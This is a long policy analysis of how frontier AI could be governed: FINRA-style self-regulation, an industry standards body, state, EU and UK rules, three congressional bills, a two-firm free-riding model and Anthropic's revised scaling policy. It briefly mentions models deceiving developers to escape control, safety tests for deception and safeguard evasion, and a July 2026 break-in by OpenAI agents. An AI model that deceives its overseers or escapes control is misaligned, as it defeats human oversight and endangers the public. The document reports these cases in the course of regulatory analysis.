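American stockbrokers have a much stronger arrangement. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, has worked through self-regulatory organisations (SROs) since 1934. A company that wants to sell shares can choose between stock exchanges such as Nasdaq, which are SROs, but according to Thomas, a brokerage and each of its registered representatives must join one particular SRO, FINRA, to trade securities. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's.

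FINRA's rules cover, among other things, how firms treat customers, supervise employees and keep records, as well as fraud and money laundering. FINRA writes the rules itself, but the SEC can reject them and requires a majority of FINRA's directors to come from outside the industry.

Small changes to the rules take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them. The public then has 60 days to comment, and the SEC can reverse the change in that time. A complete rewrite of a rule needs public comment and SEC approval first, which often takes a few months. Congress would usually need much longer to change a law.

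FINRA's staff monitor and examine member firms and investigate suspected offences. They can fine a firm, make it repay customers, suspend it or permanently bar it from the business. A firm that disagrees can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and then to a federal court.

FINRA's smaller penalties work largely because it can also bar a brokerage firm. The law requires these firms to belong to FINRA, so a barred firm can't join a more relaxed organisation or operate alone, and other firms can't decline to join. FINRA gets this power from Congress, and its members could not have created it by agreement among themselves.

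### FINRA's mixed record

Critics say that FINRA is too gentle with the firms that fund it. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, gives the example of FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors, which it did not use on any firm in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting searched public records of complaints, regulatory problems and ties to expelled firms, and found at least 13 brokerages that it thought should have received the label. SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it may be quicker than others to see misconduct, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

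Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay several million dollars occasionally than to comply fully with the rules. Whistleblowers have accused FINRA of doing little about problem brokers at major firms such as JPMorgan Chase, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it for favouring the industry over small investors.

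Earlier failures were more serious. In 1994, when FINRA's predecessor ran the Nasdaq exchange, a scandal broke over dealers there who avoided quoting share prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide, at investors' expense. The SEC responded by demanding more varied governing boards, with seats for members of the public. Later, Bernard Madoff ran an enormous fraud for years while also running a brokerage, and FINRA set up an office for whistleblowers after his arrest.

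FINRA and its predecessor had strong legal powers throughout, so these failures happened because they missed misconduct or didn't act on it. The Nasdaq scandal is a particular problem for supporters of industry-agreed standards, because it shows that competitors with a shared organisation can also settle into habits that hurt the public.

Thomas sees the long record of scandals and reforms as an advantage, since a new body could learn from it. He notes that the SEC has compared SROs with other arrangements and repeatedly concluded that their expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the danger of capture. The SEC has an interest in this conclusion, because it would need many more staff to do FINRA's work itself. But it would also have good reasons to speak up if it thought the system was failing badly.

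### Copying FINRA for AI

Thomas wants Congress to create a similar system for frontier AI. Every developer above a certain size would have to join, and the law could measure size by computing power, revenue or research spending. A new federal agency would supervise the system, drawing on the expertise of the government's testing centre, CAISI. The Frontier Model Forum would become the SRO and would write and enforce the rules, but the agency would have the final say, partly because the US Constitution limits how much government power Congress can hand to a private body.

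The rules might require a minimum period of testing before release, a minimum share of revenue for safety work, and outside audits. They would cover only catastrophic risks, such as weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure and AI systems that act dangerously on their own. Members' fees would pay for this and let the Forum offer higher salaries than the government can.

In Thomas's example of how the system would work, a developer trains a model that scores above the limit on one of the Forum's tests for biological risk. The developer must then run further tests and submit the results before it can release the model. If the results are bad, it has to add protections or keep the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the Forum can suspend the model and fine the company, with the force of federal law. If the Forum does nothing, the government agency could go to court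 itself.

This would give the Forum much more power than it has now over companies that break its rules or refuse to join. A company could not avoid a safety rule by leaving, and one that ignored the rule could lose the right to operate. Because Congress would have approved the cooperation, members could also agree on safety rules without breaking antitrust law.

An AI body might, however, find it harder to discipline its members than FINRA does with brokers. FINRA can expel one of its 3,000 firms without much effect on the financial system. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, all of them rich and politically powerful. Officials might hesitate to suspend a leading model because doing so could disrupt thousands of businesses that depend on it. FINRA's critics already say that it goes easy on its largest members, and nearly all of an AI body's members would be large.

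Thomas admits that a small membership concentrates power, and he asks for strong protection for whistleblowers and an agency that is willing to intervene. He also sees a benefit in small numbers, because a regulator with a dozen companies to watch could study each of them closely, whereas Madoff could hide among thousands of brokers. That may be true of public releases, but it is less certain for models that a developer trains and uses only internally.

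The board's composition is another weak point. Thomas would give every member company a seat and add independent directors. With twelve companies, the board would need at least thirteen independent directors to match FINRA's rule that outsiders form the majority. Few people understand frontier AI well without having worked for a company that builds it.

Thomas thinks Congress could pass such a law because each side would get something it wants. People worried about safety would get rules with real penalties. The industry would help write those rules, and would face one set instead of a different set in every state. California's bill SB 813 would instead let developers volunteer to be checked by licensed private organisations, in return for some protection in court. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme leaves the competitive pressure in place, because a company in a hurry can decline to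 take part.

### Hassabis's proposal for a standards body

The idea moved from legal theory to practical politics in July 2026, when Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American standards body for frontier AI. He suggested either a partnership between government and industry or a self-regulatory organization like FINRA, in both cases under federal oversight. The industry would provide most of the money, because the body would need excellent researchers and a lot of computing power. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, whose developers let anyone download their models.

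The body would use benchmarks to decide which models counted as frontier models, and it would update its safety tests perhaps every three months. It would test for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, and for signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Models from start-ups and universities that fell below the frontier would be exempt. In a serious situation, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

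At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them to be sold in the United States, wherever its developer was based. Other countries might rely on the results too, and Kahn compares this with the way many drug regulators abroad follow the US Food and Drug Administration. But the requirement would not apply to a government that built a powerful model for its own army rather than for sale.

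The proposal attracted unusually wide support. Satya Nadella of Microsoft endorsed it, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, saw merit in it, although he generally opposed regulating technology companies. Yoshua Bengio understood why Hassabis wanted to begin with volunteers, but asked for a clear plan to make the system compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

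According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Dario Amodei favoured a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, which could block models from the day it opened, over starting with a voluntary stage. This difference matters because a voluntary stage may last much longer than its supporters intend.

### How the plan lost its government backing

Hassabis hoped to have the body running by the end of the year and called the signals from the Trump administration "very positive" in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Within days, Bloomberg reported that the White House was considering a similar plan, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. Although the SEC is a financial regulator, it would have supervised the new body because, Kahn explains, no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers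 to self-regulatory organizations and oversee them.

The White House drafted an executive order, but it stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed the plan, according to the Chinese journalist 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Stan reports that the draft also lacked enough support inside the administration, and that officials had in effect shelved it by the end of the summer. The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to reach agreement within the industry before the government got more involved.

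This condition was hard to meet, because the plan had stalled partly over disagreement within the industry. When a government waits for consensus, each large company gets almost a veto over rules that its competitors are ready to accept. Meta and Nvidia were willing to make some promises about safety, since they signed the White House's voluntary accord in September, but they objected to this plan, which could have led to compulsory tests.

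### What the three companies are planning

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic carried on without the government. Their representatives had met regularly as a working group since July. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* revealed that the talks were already under way when Amodei publicly called on 12 September for cooperation on testing and audits. Three days later OpenAI confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea. Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's government relations, said the discussions had gone on for several weeks.

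The details come from unnamed people who spoke to the same news outlet for The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, published on 24 September. They said that the companies hoped to launch the Standards Authority by the end of the year or early in 2027. It would have four main jobs:

- support tests by outside organisations before developers release a model
- write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
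- work out how developers should carry out the voluntary safety promises they have already made
- accredit the organisations and individuals who audit developers

One company may now report an incident that another would treat as a minor fault, and a common definition would let people compare their records. Accrediting auditors could make it harder for a developer to hire a friendly one who knows little about AI. Many existing promises are so general that a company can claim to have kept them whatever it does, so it would help to specify what each one requires.

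The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. CAISI already does some of this work for the government, but some members of the group thought CAISI might lack the resources to test increasingly complex models. They wanted additional tests but had not settled how the two organisations would divide the work. The group had also not decided on membership. It expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first evaluations, although their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough.

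The group was considering well-known people from both political parties to lead the Authority. Those considered for chief executive, chair and similar posts included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump White House on AI; Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser; and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state. Possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded the independent testing organisation METR, and Paul Christiano, a board member of the OpenAI Foundation who also advises CAISI. The companies had not yet formally approached everyone on the list.

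The choice of leaders would matter less than the Authority's access to models and its funding. The Council on Foreign Relations article, written in July about Hassabis's version, points out that outside testers currently see only what a developer agrees to show them, under a confidentiality agreement that covers one release at a time. The article calls for neutral donors to pay for writing standards and for developers to pay for shared testing equipment. It draws a parallel with credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose debt they rated and lost much of the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

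They also identify a danger that FINRA never faced. A body with early access to every frontier model would be one of the world's most attractive targets for spies, and its test results might themselves be military secrets. It would need strong security before it could safely do its job, so a launch within a few months looks ambitious.

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the Authority had opened. Stan reported in September that its enforcement powers remained unspecified. The Authority could perhaps criticise a member publicly, withdraw its approval or expel the company. Customers and insurers might respond, especially if they had started asking for approved audits. But an expelled company could keep training and selling its models, as could one that had never joined. Rivals that agreed to impose tougher penalties could face challenges under competition law.

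The companies have therefore kept much of what FINRA does, but without the legal compulsion that makes brokers take it seriously. One person involved in the Frontier Model Forum's work doubted another organisation would solve the problem, and said companies and politicians sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new institution.

Self-regulation exists in another dangerous industry, nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island power station in 1979, American nuclear companies created their own organisation to improve safety, and Thomas notes that the government does not formally supervise it. However, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission watches the power stations closely and can act if the industry's efforts fail. No federal agency has comparable power over frontier AI developers.

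## The view that neither route works without law

Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, thinks competition can push AI companies to be safer but cannot ensure that all of them are safe enough. In his essay *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025), he distinguishes "creating pressure to be safer" from "making sure nobody acts unsafely".

The pressure works best when customers can see the fault. That same month, users complained that ChatGPT had started to flatter them excessively, and OpenAI's chief executive promised to fix it as soon as possible. Adler expects that once one company solves a problem like this, its rivals will have to solve it quickly too. But ordinary customers would not notice if a model lacked a filter against weapons questions.

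The remaining difficulty, which Adler calls the adoption problem, is getting every relevant developer, including the least willing, to adopt practices that are safe enough. Even safety frameworks spread slowly. Meta published its first one 17 months after Anthropic did. Adler concludes that the race needs a legal floor, meaning minimum practices that every developer must follow, though he doesn't accuse Anthropic of claiming that the race is sufficient.

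Industry agreements have the same weakness. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Democratic senator Schiff of California (2026) welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies, but argues that only legislation can require every company to have them.

In Transformer's *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's law on frontier AI, described how safety standards can fall without a law. In his example, one company tests a model for six months, while its rival tests for three and launches first. The careful company loses customers, so it cuts its later tests to three months, then two, then one.

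### What existing laws take from company frameworks

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's, and say these frameworks became a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. Legislators borrowed heavily from the companies partly for political reasons. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, had caused a fierce argument and been vetoed. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), state legislators then concentrated more on transparency and less on making developers liable for harm.

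California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, what protections they use and how they secure their model weights. The law also gives some weight to consensus standards, because the framework must explain how the company takes account of national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices.

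A large developer must also publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and regularly send the state a summary of its risk assessments for models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it close to SB 53. From 1 January 2027, large developers will have to publish their safety protocols, follow them, and report incidents within 72 hours. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. Illinois has also passed a frontier safety bill, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

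Future of Privacy Forum notes that the California and New York laws count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident would cause the deaths, injuries or property damage. Their definitions of a reportable incident generally require actual harm, but they also cover some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape control. A company might therefore not have to report an escape that injures nobody, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents.

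The European Union's AI Act applies to more developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, and it covers foreign developers that offer such models in the EU. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

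A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives the details. Companies that sign it write a safety and security framework and submit it to the European Commission's AI Office. They also send the office a report on each model before release. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses, as Meta did in 2025, still has to show in another way that it complies with the Act.

The duties began in August 2025, and the Act's timetable gave the Commission power to fine these developers from August 2026. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in annual sales could be fined €600 million, whereas California's $1 million penalty equals about half an hour of its sales.

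### A duty to publish and a duty to be safe

The two state laws turn a company's public promises into legal obligations, but let the company decide how much to promise. Suppose one developer publishes a plan with strict weapons filters and months of testing. Another publishes a plan with a week of testing and lets its managers release the model whatever the results. Both plans can comply with the laws. The first developer breaks the law if it stops using its filters, but the second never had to install any.

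This gives companies a reason to promise less. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic has published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. A state therefore may not be able to enforce the more ambitious promises in Anthropic's RSP.

Bores's argument about testing times also has a limit, because the RAISE Act doesn't set a minimum testing period. A company that wants to cut its tests from six months to three can change its protocol. Customers, journalists and officials can see that it has lowered its standard, and their reaction may deter it, but the shorter tests are still legal. The version that New York's legislature first passed banned the release of a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor's changes removed that ban.

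European law comes closer to imposing a duty to be safe, because the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks as well as describe them. Under the Code, a company sets its own limit on acceptable risk in advance and promises not to proceed if a model exceeds it, but the AI Office can challenge the company's judgement.

### What voluntary cooperation leaves out in Britain

Britain is a useful test of voluntary cooperation because it has a respected government testing body and no law on frontier AI. The AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, examines models that developers agree to show it. *Guardrails for growth*, published by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, praises the institute's work but identifies ten gaps in the country's protections.

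Several of these gaps are in legal powers. The institute is not a regulator, so a developer can refuse to let it test a model before release, keep an incident secret, or go ahead with a model the institute considers unsafe. Developers do not have to submit evidence of safety before release, and the government lacks the power to restrict or halt a model's deployment.

The committee, whose members come from three parties, also found too little independent checking of safety claims and too few controls on models that companies train and use internally. It wants stronger safeguards before a developer releases a model's weights, because the developer can't take them back. It found further gaps in compensation for victims and protection for whistleblowers, and no official definition of acceptable harm and risk.

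That missing definition is the hardest gap to fill. Parliament could fairly easily impose a duty to report incidents, but it can't require an acceptable level of safety until someone defines it. The committee believes a government accountable to Parliament should decide, with advice from researchers and industry. It recommends targeted laws on known risks, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention, but doubts that any of these would be enough alone.

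### The three proposals in Congress

The United States has no comparable federal law either, but by early December 2026 members of Congress had three serious proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

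This last point is a considerable change from the Great American AI Act, a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good unless Congress narrowed its effect on state laws.

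Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least demanding of the December proposals. It relies on independent organisations to check developers and sets no binding federal safety standards. Obernolte co-led the original version, introduced in July with sponsors from both parties, but has not formally joined the new one.

Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. Independent organisations would again do the checking. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect put the Trump administration's current approach into law.

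The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy, goes furthest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before release or internal use. The models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the Commerce Secretary could block any that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

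The draft would let CAISI, the government's testing centre, order developers to limit the growth of their models' capabilities and to maintain a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use this power to ban fully automated AI research, a limit that a company acting alone could not easily impose on itself.

The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the proposal as a minimum that states can exceed, with civil penalties for violations. Jacobs said Americans' safety should never depend "on a company's promise". Her proposal is the only one of the three that clearly addresses Adler's adoption problem by requiring a level of safety. It would also give officials great power over a few companies, so the safeguards for companies that dispute a decision would matter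 a great deal.

### Competition above a legal minimum

A law can set a minimum safety standard and still let developers compete to exceed it. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) proposed such a system two years before these drafts.

In the Brookings model, companies and civil society groups would develop standards together under supervision. The market would reward companies that exceeded the standards. Auditors and regulators would check compliance, and companies that fell short would face penalties. The government would mostly oversee this process instead of dictating technical practices.

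Suppose the agreed standard required every frontier developer to block known universal jailbreaks. A company could still compete by finding new jailbreaks faster or blocking fewer harmless questions. If its method worked well, the standard could later require every developer to use it. Brookings compares this with mobile phone standards, which have moved from 1G to 5G as the technology improved.

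The article gives two precedents besides FINRA. An industry-led group writes rules to prevent electricity blackouts, under the supervision of a federal energy regulator. In medicine, courts can use the profession's standards when they decide whether a doctor is liable. A court could treat an AI developer in a similar way, even without a new regulator, if the industry had agreed on a clear enough standard.

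The weak point is the idea that the market will reward developers for exceeding the minimum. Brookings takes this idea from cybersecurity, but Amodei's complaint about losing customers over strict biology filters suggests that the AI market may penalize those developers instead. A government could create the reward itself, for instance by buying AI services only from developers that exceed the minimum.

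Companies' own policies may help a little. In version 3 of its RSP, Anthropic promised to make a significant effort to match a competitor's more effective protections if the cost was similar. Williams and Freund would like other companies to make the same promise. This would help good practices spread when they cost little, but a legal minimum matters most for expensive ones.

### Slow laws and immature tests

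Congress may take too long to set that minimum. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Even if the SAFE AI Act passed, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, about as long as Anthropic had been using strict weapons filters at all when the draft appeared. The emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once, but officials would have to recognise the danger in time to use it.

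Governments have faster tools than legislation. According to Brookings, when Congress stalled on cybersecurity, President Obama signed an executive order in 2013 to start voluntary work on common standards. The next year, the antitrust authorities announced that companies could generally share cyber threat information without breaking competition law. A similar statement on AI safety could come quickly and would make industry cooperation easier, but it could not compel a reluctant developer to do anything.

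A law passed quickly might also entrench bad methods. Hyperdimensional's *Quick Hits* compares AI with car brakes, for which American regulations prescribe tests in minute technical detail. That detail helps courts and regulators hold carmakers to account, but *Quick Hits* argues that nobody yet understands AI models, their uses or their failures well enough to write such detailed rules for them.

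Anthropic's experience supports this objection. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, but the company still couldn't say whether they were dangerous. A statute that made those tests the official measure of safety would have been out of date almost immediately. However, much of what the Commons committee wants doesn't depend on good tests. Developers can report incidents, give evaluators access and protect whistleblowers while the science improves. The objection is much stronger against a required level of safety, which is what makes the SAFE AI Act stricter than the others.

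Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, would avoid detailed rules. In a statement on the FRONTIER Act carried by Capitol Releases, he said that "freezing them in place won't work" and called for a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes. These verifiers could change their tests faster than Congress could change a statute. But they would still face the same scientific uncertainty, and developers might choose the least demanding one unless the government supervised them closely.

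An article in Fortune (2026) rejects the premise that pre-release tests can determine how risky a model is. It notes that everyone is capable of crime, yet we don't imprison everyone as a precaution. The comparison is weak for a model whose weights anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the model once it has caused harm. But the article is right that some dangers show up only in use, so a law that relied entirely on pre-release tests would miss them.

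### The limits of national law

Most of the developers that worry British legislators are in the United States and China. In December 2026, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, cited this in arguing against compulsory independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that he warned Britain could lose access to technology developed overseas if it legislated alone.

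A country can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they sell there, as the EU does. This works best when the market is large and developers don't want to lose it. Britain has less bargaining power, and Reynolds may be right that some companies would delay their models there or withhold them. The United States has much more, because many of the leading developers are American. A federal law could cover how they train models and use them internally, as well as what they sell.

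Even American law would not stop a Chinese developer from publishing a model's weights. The Commons committee notes that Chinese companies are releasing more open-weight models, which are cheap, easy to adopt and difficult to control. It has asked for evidence on how Britain could use its G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a global convention on AI safety. National laws could still reduce the danger from the companies they cover, but they would not solve the free-riding problem between countries.

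### Whether governments are willing to act

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, said in February 2026 that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Williams and Freund accept that the political climate was difficult, but they argue that if only regulation can solve the collective action problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it.

Anthropic circulated its own federal bill to lawmakers, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He thought the bill might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model and could prevent stronger rules later. If he is right, Anthropic can't blame weak regulation entirely on reluctant politicians.

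Politicians had also become less reluctant to regulate AI by then. Bullock dates the change to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos. Before that, Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing national security concerns about AI and trying to override state safety laws. By December, Congress had draft bills that would let the government block a model, and one of them had a Republican sponsor.

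None of the three has become law, and the current Congress ends in early January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the new Congress, which may help the SAFE AI and MONITOR proposals, but a bill will still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

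## Free-riding: what happens when one developer is stricter than the rest

A developer that adopts a costly safety rule alone may lose customers to rivals that don't, or it may attract people who want a safer product. An example with two firms and invented numbers shows how much depends on which happens.

### A two-firm example

Suppose each firm earns 10 from its AI models, and a strict safety policy costs 2. Accidents and misuse at either firm can hurt both, for example through lawsuits and lost public trust. The expected harm to each firm is 1 if both are strict, 4 if only one is, and 6 if neither is. If only one firm is strict, it also loses an amount t to its lax rival, whose models can launch sooner and refuse fewer questions.

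If both firms are strict, each gets 10 − 2 − 1 = 7. If both are lax, each gets 10 − 6 = 4. If they differ, the strict firm gets 10 − 2 − 4 − t = 4 − t, and the lax one gets 10 − 4 + t = 6 + t.

| One firm's payoff | Rival is strict | Rival is lax |
|---|---|---|
| If it is strict | 7 | 4 − t |
| If it is lax | 6 + t | 4 |

Both firms do better when both are strict than when both are lax. Whether they get there depends on t.

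If t is below 0, the strict firm gains customers from the lax one. With t at −0.5, a firm facing a strict rival gets 7 by being strict and 5.5 by being lax. Facing a lax rival, it gets 4.5 by being strict and 4 by being lax. A firm does better by being strict whatever its rival does, so the leader route is enough. The first firm to be strict helps mainly by showing the other that customers like strictness.

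If t is between 0 and 1, each firm does best by matching the other. When t is 0.5, a firm with a strict rival earns 7 by being strict and 6.5 by being lax, while a firm with a lax rival earns 3.5 by being strict and 4 by being lax. The firms can therefore end up both strict or both lax. This suits an industry agreement, because two firms that trust each other to keep it have no reason to break it. A leader can also succeed if its rival sees that it will stay strict, since the rival then earns more by following. Until the rival follows, though, the leader earns less than if it had stayed lax.

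If t is above 1, a firm does better by being lax, whatever its rival does. When t is 3, a lax firm gets 9 instead of 7 if its rival is strict, and 4 instead of 1 if its rival is lax. Both firms therefore choose to be lax and get 4 each, although they would each get 7 if both were strict. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A firm that goes first with stricter standards only loses customers to its rival, and each member of an agreement is tempted to cheat.

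A fine can change this. If each lax firm has to pay more than t, a firm does better by being strict whatever its rival does. With t at 3 and a fine of 4, a firm with a strict rival gets 7 if it is strict and 5 if it is lax. With a lax rival, it gets 1 if it is strict and 0 if it is lax. Under a smaller fine, between t − 1 and t, each firm again does best by matching its rival. Such a fine would most obviously come from law, because a private body can collect one only from companies that choose to remain members. The fine also has to be large, and California's maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with what a big developer could lose by launching months late.

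Real companies make this choice more than once. Suppose the two firms choose every year, t is 3, and each threatens to be lax forever if the other cheats. A firm that cheats gains 2 in the first year and loses 3 in every later year. Cheating doesn't pay if the firm values each year's income at 40 percent or more of the previous year's. Two patient firms can therefore keep an agreement without a fine, as long as each can see what the other is doing. But the threat is useless against a firm that thinks one year's lead will decide the race, and developers close to automating AI research may think so.

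The example counts only harm to the firms themselves. Most victims of a biological attack would be members of the public, so society has a stronger interest in strictness than either firm does. The value of t also differs between safety measures. A developer that adds a weapons filter may lose a few biologists' business, whereas one that goes a year without training new models could lose its place at the frontier.

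### Making strictness pay

Amodei tries to lower t through recruitment. In his November essay, he writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. A strict firm in this position loses some customers but gains scarce researchers.

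Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, likes this effect but suspects that it exaggerates demand, because candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its practices (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Recruitment also works only for practices that candidates can see and care about, which may not include dull improvements to computer security.

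Amodei admits that a leading company can do more to improve its rivals' safety practices but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks the harm outweighs the benefit, because rivals copy the leader's speed as well as its safety practices, and he considers even Anthropic's practices badly inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still set an example.

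### What Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest case of a developer deciding that it could no longer promise to be strict alone. In the original policy, which it hoped rivals would copy, Anthropic promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low, whatever other developers did. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced that promise with two lists: what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals, and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the second list alone.

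The lists are nearly the same for weapons that a person with basic technical training could make. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve the filters and security it introduced in 2025, and expects these to meet its recommendation for the industry.

Anthropic's own plans for models that can automate AI research differ from what it recommends for the industry. It recommends that a developer of such models make a strong argument that even the best-equipped states could not use or steal them to cause a catastrophe. The developer should also be able to withstand malicious employees and have controls that bind its chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to attempt ambitious research on security, keep central records of all its critical AI development, and test its models' behavior systematically. It also plans to become better at finding jailbreaks than all the outsiders it pays to look for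 them. A company could complete all of these substantial projects and still be unable to make the argument Anthropic recommends.

When Anthropic announced the new policy, it said it had replaced the old one because its tests were inconclusive, the political climate had turned against regulation, and it might be unable to meet the old requirements for future models without outside help. Anthropic could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so loosely that it was sure to meet them, but it said this would have defeated the purpose of the levels.

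According to Karnofsky, Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that its models would cross the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect them against state-backed attackers in that time without pausing development, possibly for years, or restricting the models severely enough to have a similar effect. In the terms of the example, t was small enough for Anthropic to bear when it installed the 2025 filters, but would have been enormous for a pause lasting years.

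The rewrite was therefore a response to a burden that Anthropic expected but had not yet faced. Karnofsky first pushed for it in February 2025, three months before the company switched on its strict protections. He says the old promises were already distorting the company's work. Staff preparing for the higher levels could either take on projects that would probably fail, or make ordinary improvements and hope that the requirements would not apply soon.

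In place of the old promise, Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it grades its own progress. The company does not have to delay a model if it misses a goal. Karnofsky expects embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to replace much of the pressure that came from the threat of a pause, but he calls this an open question. He thinks realistic goals may even work better, just as a runner may go faster when trying to beat a personal record than a world record.

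### The three promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic still makes three promises about its competitors that commit it to being strict under certain conditions. Two apply only to models that can automate AI research, which Anthropic calls highly capable models.

If Anthropic is clearly ahead of its rivals, it promises to delay such a model until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Caution costs little in that position because no rival is close enough to take its customers, so t is near zero. The promise lapses once Anthropic believes it has lost its significant lead.

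Anthropic also promises to at least match its competitors' protections if all those with such models can make the same argument. Like a firm with t between 0 and 1, it will be strict if the others are. But the promise depends on all of them, so a single careless developer is enough to suspend it.

Anthropic's remaining promise is to try to match a competitor's better protections when they cost about the same. This does not require it to delay a model.

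None of these promises covers a close race against a careless rival, where t is likely to be highest. In April 2026, Anthropic added that it might pause in other cases too, and called this mainly a clarification.

The definition of a highly capable model determines when the two stronger promises begin. In Anthropic's current version, a model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means making two years' progress in one. If developers normally increased their effective computing power ninefold in a year, counting both larger computers and better methods, they would have to increase it about 81-fold.

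In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that the threshold would not be met if AI tools only offset a slowdown from other causes. A model could therefore do a great deal of research without triggering the promises. In September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. That is close to the situation the threshold is meant to cover, although he did not say that progress had doubled.

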